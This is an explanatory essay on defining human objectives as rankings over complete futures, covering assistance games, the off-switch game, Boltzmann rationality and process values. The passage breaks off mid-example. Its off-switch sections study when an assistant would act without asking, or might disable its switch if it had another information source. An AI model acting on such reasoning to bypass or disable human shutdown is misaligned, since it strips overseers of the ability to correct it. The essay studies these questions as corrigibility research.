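# Defining human objectives as rankings over entire possible futures

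## What it means to define an objective as a ranking of futures

One influential account in artificial intelligence research treats a person's objective as a preference ordering over possible futures. For any two futures, the ordering specifies which one the person prefers or whether the person is indifferent. Each future is a complete course of events from now on, including everything the person might care about. A machine is helpful if its actions lead towards futures that rank high in that person's ordering. The account belongs to the theory of assistance games, which are mathematical models where a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows at the start. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has set out this account in several works.

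Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead, in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience of it. Russell claims that you could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. He grants that nobody could run this test, because real choices never come with the futures spelled out. Someone choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner, for example, knows little more about the two futures than the job titles.

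The films are meant to remove doubts that come from thin descriptions. In Russell's example, a careers adviser asks a school leaver to choose between becoming a librarian and becoming a miner, and she answers that she is uncertain. She may not know how much she would mind coal dust compared with book dust, and she doesn't know how she would make the best of either career or whether the local mine will stay open. A full film of each life would settle all of this. Russell concludes that choices between job titles are only indirect evidence of a person's preferences, which concern whole lives. He compares the choice to trying durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others liken to sewage. A person who has never tasted durian does not know whether they will like it, yet there is already a fact about whether they will. Russell thinks the same is true of the two films. The argument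 depends heavily on this comparison, which treats the preference between two lives as existing before anyone watches.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. The definition uses lotteries because no action leads to one certain future. A person who decides to become a librarian, for example, could end up with many different lives, some much better than others. Someone could rank every complete future and still have no settled view about how much risk of the worst life to accept for a chance of the best.

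The definition matters because of what Russell builds on it. *Human Compatible* contains three principles for beneficial machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

All three depend on what "preferences" means, and the first makes preferences the machine's only aim. If something that matters to a person falls outside that person's preferences, the machine has no reason to protect it.

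### A ranking of three futures

Suppose Ruth has three possible futures. In future A, she moves to the coast and trains as a boatbuilder. In future B, she keeps her present job and stays near her father. In future C, she takes a better-paid office job in the capital and dislikes it. Each letter stands for a whole course of events, including her father's health and how her friends get on, and the one-sentence description is only a label.

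X ≿ Y means that Ruth likes X at least as much as Y. She prefers X to Y when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Her ordering is complete if at least one of the two holds for every pair of futures. A complete ordering of three futures therefore compares all three pairs (A and B, B and C, A and C). If neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds, the two futures are incomparable for her and her ordering is incomplete. Russell's wording of the two-films test assumes completeness, because the viewer may only choose the first film, choose the second or declare indifference. None of these answers fits a viewer who has seen both films in full and still cannot compare them.

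A ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Comparing the films two at a time does not guarantee this, because a person's preferences could form a cycle. Russell gives the example of someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza a robot serves, this person would prefer one of the others. The robot can act only on the consistent part of the preferences, such as preferring any of these pizzas to none. Russell claims only that an adult's preferences over whole lives are "roughly consistent", which is weaker than transitivity.

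Suppose now that Ruth prefers A to B and B to C. A utility function is a rule that gives each future a number, with higher numbers for futures she likes more. If only the order counts, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 serve as well as 100, 2 and 1. Lotteries put more into the numbers. Offer Ruth a choice between B for certain and a lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C with probability 1 − p. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she keeps B. Say that she is indifferent at p = 0.8. Give A the utility 1 and C the utility 0. The utility of B must then equal the average utility of the lottery:

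u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

On this scale, the step up from C to B is four times as large as the step from B to A. Numbers that show the relative size of such steps are called cardinal utilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that they exist if a person's preferences meet certain conditions.

Completeness is easy to confuse with another requirement, which is that the ranking should take in everything the person cares about. Russell's word for this is "all-encompassing". Completeness concerns pairs of futures, whereas all-encompassing scope concerns the features that count in comparing them. Ruth could rank her futures purely by her bank balance at sixty. That ordering has a verdict on every pair, with equal balances as ties, so it is complete, and it ignores both her father and the boats. She could also weigh everything she cares about and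 still reach no verdict between A and B, in which case the scope is full and the ordering has a gap. (The phrase "complete futures" does not help, since there the adjective describes the things in the ranking and says nothing about whether the ranking has gaps.)

A gap in the ranking leaves a machine without instructions for certain pairs of futures. A missing feature is probably more dangerous, because the machine then has clear instructions that are wrong. It will give up any amount of the missing feature for a slight gain in something the ranking does include.

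To cover an entire future, the films must also show more than the phrase "a future life you might lead" suggests. In Russell's account, preferences reach arbitrarily far into the future and can concern other people's lives, and altruism means giving a large weight to how others fare. If Ruth cares what becomes of her town after her death, a film that stops at her funeral leaves out part of what she is ranking.

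### Where the definition came from

Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 the theologian Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximize expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of how much good the money does a particular person.

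Bernoulli began with the utility of outcomes and used it to value gambles. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed this order. According to HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, their theory starts with preferences over lotteries and derives preferences over outcomes from them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with an earlier form of the idea, which von Neumann rediscovered. The theory emerged during a dispute with economists who held to ordinalism, the view that only the order of a person's preferences has any scientific meaning. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage went further and derived a person's probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences among acts. He acknowledged that the person in such a theory is idealized and, unlike real people, never makes mistakes.

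The mathematics puts hardly any limit on what people may have preferences about. EconPort's teaching page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* defines a lottery as a probability distribution over a known, finite set of outcomes, which might be sums of money, goods or events. Russell's definition replaces those outcomes with complete futures. This changes the task a great deal, because nobody can list complete futures the way an economist can list sums of money.

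Artificial intelligence adopted the same framework in its early decades. Researchers judged a machine's intelligence by how well its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives, which the researchers supplied. Russell calls this the standard model and wants to replace it. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives and should pursue ours. The objective is then in the person rather than the machine, and the machine has to learn about it from what people choose, request, command or leave undone.

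That move has a drawback. When engineers write an objective into a machine, it has whatever structure they gave it, and if they wrote a utility function, the ordering is complete and transitive by construction. Nobody wrote Ruth's objective, so its structure depends on Ruth, and her ordering may not be complete or transitive.

Russell's earlier article *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* states the first principle in terms of "human values". By 2019 he had switched to "preferences" because, as *Human Compatible* explains, critics had misunderstood "values". Russell meant the sense used in economics and AI, where value is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, including a pizza. Critics took the word in its everyday sense, as what people use to help resolve moral dilemmas, so they thought he planned to install a moral code and asked whose code it would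 be. The misunderstanding has lasted. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, argued in an essay that people will never agree on one set of values for machines, and his *Human-Compatible AI* reports Russell's reply. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field believed there was a single universal set of values to put into the machine. The proposal is for machines to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer.

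"Preferences" also has a drawback: in ordinary use it suggests tastes, but here it has to cover loyalties and moral convictions too. Russell does not always use the word. In the talk *AI* (2024), Russell instead describes machines that are to act in human "interests" while remaining uncertain what those interests are. The choice of word matters because many people would say that a smoker's preferences and interests differ.

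### Description, standard or convention

The claim that a person's objective is a ranking of complete futures can be a description of people's minds, a standard for machines, or a modelling convention. Distinguishing these is useful because evidence that refutes the claim as a description may not refute it as a convention.

Read as a description, the claim is that Ruth's current psychology already determines how she would rank the films. Russell treats the claim this way when he compares the films to durian. He also says it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference exists if it had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice. The claim relies mostly on hypothetical choices, since nobody ever gets to watch the films. Psychology experiments are directly relevant to this version of the claim, because if people's answers depend on how a question is put, it becomes doubtful that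 they had a ranking beforehand.

As a standard, the claim concerns what counts as a machine doing its job well, and Russell's first principle is a standard of this kind. A critic can accept that people have preferences but reject the standard on moral grounds, by denying that a machine should always satisfy them. The standard still depends on the description, because a machine can't be judged against Ruth's ranking where she has none.

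The claim is more modest if it is read as a modelling convention. Researchers need a utility function to do the mathematics, so they treat the person as if one guided her choices. Russell comes close to this in a note to *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The person in the model has a reward function, which gives a number to each state and action, but she "knows" it only in the sense that she acts as if she did. People likewise hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule. *Human Compatible* gives a similar example of a cyclist without brakes who would rather hit a wall at ten miles per hour than at twenty, a rational choice that the cyclist makes without calculating anything. Such a convention only needs to give good results, and it stops doing so when real people differ too much from the model.

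Russell writes that the notion of a preference is "an idealization that fails to match reality in several ...". His first example is that people are not born with the preferences they have as adults, so their preferences must change. He adopts the idealization provisionally and takes up the difficulties in a later chapter. He can also rely on a weaker claim, that to keep machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. It is much easier to believe that people can do this than that they have a full ranking of futures. But this ability doesn't help an assistant with Ruth's choice between the coast and her father, and most of what people want from an assistant is help with choices like hers.

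Some critics of this definition doubt that a ranking of futures can capture the value people place on how a result comes about, or that a sum of rewards can represent such a ranking. Others point to how people handle risk, to pairs of futures that nobody can rank, and to evidence that people form preferences only when asked. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine, and there are far more futures than any mind could compare.

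## How an assistance game uses the ranking

In an assistance game, the person's ranking of futures becomes a hidden quantity that the machine has to estimate from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition that later work has largely kept. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has since told the podcast AXRP that their game is meant as the simplest kind of assistance game. It has two players, a person H and an assistant R (for "robot"), and these parts:

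- S, the possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T, a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of objectives the person might have. The actual one is θ, and only the person observes it.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward for each step, which both players share.
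- P₀, a prior, meaning the probabilities that both players give at the start to each combination of first state and objective.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Both players try to make the expected value of the same sum as large as possible:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The ranking enters through θ. Given a value of θ, the reward function assigns a number to every step of a trajectory, the sum of those numbers scores the whole trajectory, and the scores put all trajectories in order. Because every trajectory has a score, the ordering is complete and transitive. The game also assumes that the gaps between scores matter, which a ranking alone does not specify. Whether a sum of rewards can express every ranking a person might have is a separate problem. The definition also calls the reward parameters "static", so Ruth's objective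 cannot change during the game. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged on AXRP that the real situation involves many people and rewards that change.

In the game, the assistant learns about θ only to increase the person's reward, and does not adopt the person's tastes as its own. By contrast, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and copied the objective would try to get coffee for itself. Because the person and the assistant share the payoff, both gain when the person teaches and the assistant learns, even though the game specifies neither as a goal.

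### One round

In the original definition, both players choose an action at each step and then see what the other did. Many versions let the person go first, which makes a round easier to follow. Suppose Ruth's assistant considers only two objectives she might have. Under one she would rather move to the coast, and under the other she would rather stay near her father. The assistant's prior probability for each is 0.5.

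Ruth acts by looking up rents in a coastal town. The assistant's model of her gives this action a probability of 0.6 if she would rather move and 0.2 if she would rather stay. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that she would rather move:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

The assistant now takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this belief, perhaps sending her a list of boatbuilding courses. The world moves to a new state, and the assistant starts the next round with its belief at 0.75. It never sees the reward.

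Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the full history. Their proof converts the game into a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), exact methods for that problem can handle only very small games.

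Uncertainty about θ changes the assistant's behaviour only because more evidence may arrive. If none could, the assistant might as well pursue the average of the possible objectives, as a machine with a fixed objective would. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats this flow of evidence while the machine is running as the main difference between Russell's model and the standard one. The article also reports that an assistant solving the game has non-negative value to the person, under certain assumptions about the assistant's prior. One assumption concerns which objectives the prior allows, because if Ruth's real objective lies outside Θ, the assistant will never learn it, however long it watches her.

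### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the 2016 paper shows why a person might act differently when an assistant is learning from her. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ. The assistant starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

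In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell takes the case where θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51. If the person thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples. The table includes the assistant's reply.

| The person makes | Worth at once | The assistant then makes | Total at θ = 0.49 | Total for any θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $45.08 | 92θ |
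| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 | 51 |
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $46.92 | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each immediately costs her two cents, but it gains her $4.10 because the assistant responds better. If she had made two staples, the assistant would have learned that she prefers staples, but not how slight her preference is.

The last column gives the range of θ in which one of each is the best signal. It beats two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and it beats two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92, so the range is about 44.6 to 55.4 cents per paperclip. The assistant's replies are also optimal. After seeing one of each, it knows θ lies in this range, where 50 of each is worth $50 and 90 of either item is worth less. After two staples, its average estimate of θ is about 0.22, and 90 staples have an expected value of about $70.

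The players do not have to agree on this code in advance. An assistant might assume that the person takes the most valuable items on her turn, as if nobody were watching. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually makes this assumption. The assistant would then infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5 and would still make 50 of each, so the person would have the same reason to send the signal for any θ in the range. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) identifies this incentive to behave informatively as the cooperative element of the game.

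Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid whose squares had different rewards. In the second half, the robot moved on its own, using the rewards it had inferred. With 500 random objectives in each condition, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results on all three measures than demonstrations that just collected the most reward. A demonstrator that just collected reward went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher was an algorithm, so the result isn't evidence that people would choose such informative routes.

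### Why deferring can beat acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a machine assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant is considering an action but does not know the action's utility, U, to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

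Suppose she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the three options have these expected values:

- Act: E[U]
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

The advantage of waiting over acting is Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the expected harm the person blocks. The advantage of waiting over switching off is Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the expected benefit she lets through. Neither advantage can be negative, and if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, both are above zero and waiting is strictly best.

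*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's with numbers. An assistant is unsure whether its user would like an expensive hotel, and its belief about U, the booking's utility to her, is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, she has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the average utility when she approves is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bookings she would refuse.

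The basic result does not depend on how strong the user's preferences are. Whatever U turns out to be, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. She only needs to know whether she prefers the future with the action or the one without it. Strength matters when the interruption itself makes her worse off. For instance, if it lowers her utility by more than 8, the assistant should book without asking.

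The result depends on several assumptions, and researchers have tested what happens without them. One is that the person's answer is reliable. Neth considers an assistant that is fairly confident about the hotel, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, because the assistant misheard or the user was deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent. Booking may be right if the assistant has good reason for its confidence, but Neth replies that this confidence comes from its prior, and nobody knows how to make sure that the prior is right. The off-switch result was attractive because it seemed to make the machine safe even if its designers got such details wrong.

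Neth adds that the assistant must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general. Waiting also differs from ordinary learning because an assistant that defers has to accept the answer, while one that is only gathering information could ignore it.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, dropped this assumption. In their example, the user wants to delete some files and knows which of two versions of an operating system she has. The assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

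| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has, and her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it asks only about version 2 code and runs version 1 code without asking, because the worst result of running version 1 code is a harmless failure. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they share a payoff. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less.

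Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the assistant in their game can learn about U only from the person's answer. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### A model of noisy choice

Real people make mistakes, so the assistant needs a model of how their choices relate to their objectives. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person tends to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, and makes a mistake less often when it would cost more. The probability of choosing option a is

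P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over every option b on offer. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. (*The Off-Switch Game* uses β the other way round, as the amount of noise.) Take the person with θ = 0.49 and suppose she thinks only about her own two items, worth $0.98, $1.00 or $1.02. With β = 1 she chooses almost at random, and makes two staples 34 percent of the time. With β = 100 she makes them about 87 percent of the time.

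*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by maximum entropy. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The Boltzmann pattern has the most entropy of these, so using it adds no further assumptions about the person. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead derives the formula from axioms. One axiom requires the relative probability of two options to stay the same when a third appears. The formula satisfies this because the ratio P(a)/P(b) = exp(β(U(a) − U(b))) depends only on the two options being compared.

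The assistant can use this ratio to measure the strength of preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, note that error-free choices can reveal a utility function only up to a non-decreasing transformation, which roughly means only its order. When choices contain errors, the frequency of those errors also indicates the size of the gap in utility. If Ruth picks one holiday over another 73 percent of the time, the formula puts the gap at about 1/β, and if she picks it 88 percent of the time, at about 2/β. The assistant can thus get cardinal numbers without offering her any lotteries.

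The method assumes that people waver only when little is at stake between the options, which seems doubtful for the choices that matter most to an assistant. Ruth might always take a ten-pound note over a five-pound note and still change her mind every week about the coast and her father. The formula would treat her wavering as evidence that the two futures are almost equally good.

Two recent papers point to other limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, usually with one fixed β for all the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β because some comparisons are more prone to bias than others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the formula describes someone who fails to optimize a reward, not someone still finding out what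 she likes. For someone still finding out, the paper uses an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one over time.

Noise also alters the off-switch result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

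Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of utility U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is uncertain and her answers depend closely on U. The second is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to beliefs with any probability distribution. Making the assistant as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then be of little use.

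### When two goals call for the same action

Some noise in a person's choices can make the person easier to understand. In the grid experiment, the robot did best when its model of the teacher included a moderate amount of noise. When the model assumed perfect choices, many different objectives predicted the same route, so the teacher could not show which one was hers.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out how bad this problem can get. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and the person will place the third and the robot the fourth. She wants either both remaining blocks at the side (the side-side goal) or one at the side and one on top, in either order (the side-top goal).

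Suppose her goal is side-side and she places her block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if she were alone, reasons that someone with the side-side goal would certainly do this. Someone with the side-top goal would do it half the time, since either placement suits her. If the robot's prior probability for side-side is b, its new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

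With b = 0.2 this comes to only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot infers that her goal is side-top, adds a block at the side, and completes the same wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling, and it holds even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational.

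The proposed remedy is a robot that assumes the person is teaching it. It models a person who considers how a literal and slightly noisy robot would respond to her. If she wanted side-top, she would place her block on top, because a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will add another there. If she wanted side-side, she would place it at the side. A block at the side therefore indicates the side-side goal, and the robot's belief in that goal approaches certainty as the assumed rationality of the person increases. This works for any prior that gives every goal a nonzero probability. The robot is then corrigible (people can correct it) within a single step.

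They prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has its own signals and sending them does not reduce the person's reward. The solution is also easy to compute in these games, because the running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

The conditions are demanding, and the paperclips example meets neither. If the assistant were fully informed, the person could make two staples and the assistant would then make 50 of each, for a total of $51.02. Having to signal her preferences costs her two cents of that. She also has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ. Rankings of complete futures are probably more like the paperclips than the blocks, because there are far more possible objectives than one action could distinguish.

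The new robot can also misread people who aren't trying to teach it. If someone with the side-top goal happens to place her block at the side first, the robot will add a second block there. With b below one third, the literal robot would have finished her shape correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their design gives people more control over the outcome whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. That seems right for a person who knows how the robot interprets her actions. Their proofs and calculations for the block example don't show how many users would know this.

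### What each result requires

Some results need only the ranking of two futures, while others need a score for every trajectory. Benavoli and colleagues have extended the off-switch game to people who find some options incomparable, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also allows incomplete orderings. The table covers the versions described above.

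| Result | Complete ordering? | Cardinal numbers? | Fixed preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state and the assistant's belief are enough for optimal play | Yes, over all trajectories | Yes, to calculate expected totals | Yes, θ is static |
| One of each is the best signal | Only over the totals the two players can produce | For the assistant's averaging over θ; order is enough for the person's choice | Yes, until the assistant has made its items |
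| Deferring to an error-free person is never worse | Only for the pair "act" and "switch off" | Only to say how much better it is | Yes, and the proposal itself must not change them |
| Deferring to a noisy person can be better | Only for the same pair | Yes, to weigh her mistakes against her corrections | Yes, as in the row above |
| Boltzmann rationality | Yes, over the options on offer | Yes, differences in utility set the probabilities | Yes, across all the choices used to estimate them |
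| The inference ceiling | Only enough to identify the best actions for each goal | No | Yes, during the round |
| One round of reasoning solves the game | Yes, over the outcomes in play | Yes, the person weighs the chances of a wrong reply | Yes, for the rest of the game |

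## What a complete future contains, and whether it can hold values about process

Suppose Ruth has spent six years on a novel and has two chapters left. Her assistant has read every draft and could write the ending in a style nobody could tell from hers. It could even alter her sentences as she types them without her noticing, so that the work would still feel like her own. Ruth wants the novel finished, and she also wants to finish it herself. The second desire is a process value, meaning that she cares how the result comes about as well as what it is. Whether an assistant that satisfies her preferences would respect this value depends on what those preferences rank.

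### End states, histories and options

The simplest things to rank are end states, snapshots of the world at one moment. Suppose that on publication day the bookshops hold the same text and Ruth has the same memories, whether she or the assistant wrote the last chapters. A ranking of end states has to treat the two cases as equal unless some trace of the assistant's work survives.

Even a detailed description of the world at one moment does not always show whether a goal has been met. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment could not establish that this had happened, because records of earlier years could be missing or false. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning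 to end. The musician would not achieve this by playing only the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

These goals concern histories, which are full sequences of states and actions. Ruth's history therefore includes the evenings when the assistant altered her sentences. Russell's complete futures are histories in this sense, so a ranking of them can place a future in which Ruth wrote her novel above one in which she only seems to have written the identical novel.

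A ranking can also depend on which options were available along the way. Suppose Ruth writes the ending of her book alone and never asks the assistant for help. In one future, the assistant would have written it if she had asked. In another, a fault she never discovers would have prevented it from doing so. Ruth does, thinks and feels the same things in both. If she wants to finish a book that she could have handed over to the assistant, only the first future gives her that.

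| Two futures to compare | Ranking end states | Ranking histories | Ranking histories with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth finishes the novel, or abandons it | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Ruth writes the ending, or the assistant secretly writes the same words | Must tie | Can differ | Can differ |
| Ruth writes the ending with help available, or with none available | Must tie | Must tie, unless the states show what was available | Can differ |

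### Sen's distinction and Nozick's machines

The economist Amartya Sen named two of these ways of describing a result. A culmination outcome is only the final result, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, in particular the act of choosing. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it himself. He ends up in the best chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same. Ruth might likewise be glad if her editor sent her a better last line, but unwilling to ask for one.

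Sen criticized economists who look only at culmination outcomes. He did not conclude that people cannot rank results, and he thought someone could sensibly maximize over comprehensive outcomes. His distinction therefore counts against an assistant that cares only about finished novels, but not necessarily against Russell's definition.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while arguing against the view that pleasure is the only good. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. They would believe they were really writing it. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

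Nozick also described a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. This machine resembles Ruth's assistant more closely than the tank does. The novel the assistant produces is real and has real readers, and only Ruth's authorship is missing.

It is less clear how much people's refusals prove, because some of the reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, roughly half of those who were told nothing about their real life chose to stay in the simulation. This weakens the claim that nearly everyone puts reality above experience, but an assistant still has to serve the people who do care about the difference.

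### Whether a film can show an achievement

Taken literally, Russell's test with the two films uses something very like Nozick's machine to find out what Ruth prefers, since each film is in effect a virtual experience of a life. If the films show her life from the inside, the one in which she writes the ending and the one in which the assistant secretly writes it could be identical at every moment. She would then have no basis for choosing between them, and the test would show her as indifferent even though she has a strong preference.

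The comparison with durian also fails here. Ruth can find out whether she likes durian by tasting it, because her liking depends on the taste. But how the experiences feel cannot determine whether she prefers writing the book to seeming to write it, because the two feel the same.

Russell can repair the test by having the film also show the assistant at work, since his definition covers everything the person might care about. Ruth the viewer then knows something that Ruth in the film never learns. She has to set aside her shock at the discovery and ask whether she minds a life in which she never finds out. That is a judgement about facts, and she could make it almost as well from a written description. I think the repair saves the definition but weakens the thought experiment, which was appealing because Ruth only had to watch and react.

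### What people give up to decide for themselves

Experiments in economics suggest that process values are common and that people will pay for them. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately measured how likely each participant thought a correct answer was. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about expected earnings would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. The participants did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Because the comparison uses the participants' own beliefs, simple overconfidence does not explain the gap.

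Suppose a participant can bet on her own answer or her partner's, and a correct answer pays $10. She gives herself a 63 percent chance of being right and her partner a 70 percent chance. Betting on herself lowers her expected winnings by a tenth, from $7.00 to $6.30. That is a mistake if the outcomes are only sums of money, but if they also include whose answer earned the money, she may have given up the 70 cents for something she wanted. An assistant that recorded only the money would treat her bet as careless and might start placing her bets for her.

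An earlier experiment by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to isolate the value of deciding. They found the terms that made each participant indifferent between making a decision and delegating it. They then offered the same people the resulting gambles with no decision attached. Most participants valued the gamble from delegating more highly than the gamble from keeping control, so they must have valued control itself enough to make up the difference.

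*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan on why people value control. The possible motives were desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. Unlike independence and power, self-reliance does not obviously involve other people, so if it is Ruth's motive, she will probably mind a machine finishing her novel as much as a person finishing it.

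The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how decisions are made. They studied it outside the laboratory by comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same local policies but cannot vote on them. People in cantons with stronger rights to vote on issues reported being more satisfied with their lives, and the difference was larger for citizens. A survey cannot rule out other differences between the groups, so the betting experiments are better evidence. However, those experiments involve small sums, not projects people have spent years on, such as writing a novel.

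### Writing the process into the future

Defenders of the ranking can reply that the description of the future should include whatever matters about the process. "The novel is finished" becomes "Ruth finishes the novel herself, without secret help". The description can also include regret, or how her preferences changed.

The philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice shows how much this can achieve. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells it. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Writing H, R and M for home, Rome and mountaineering, and ≻ for "preferred to", his preferences form a cycle:

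H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without:

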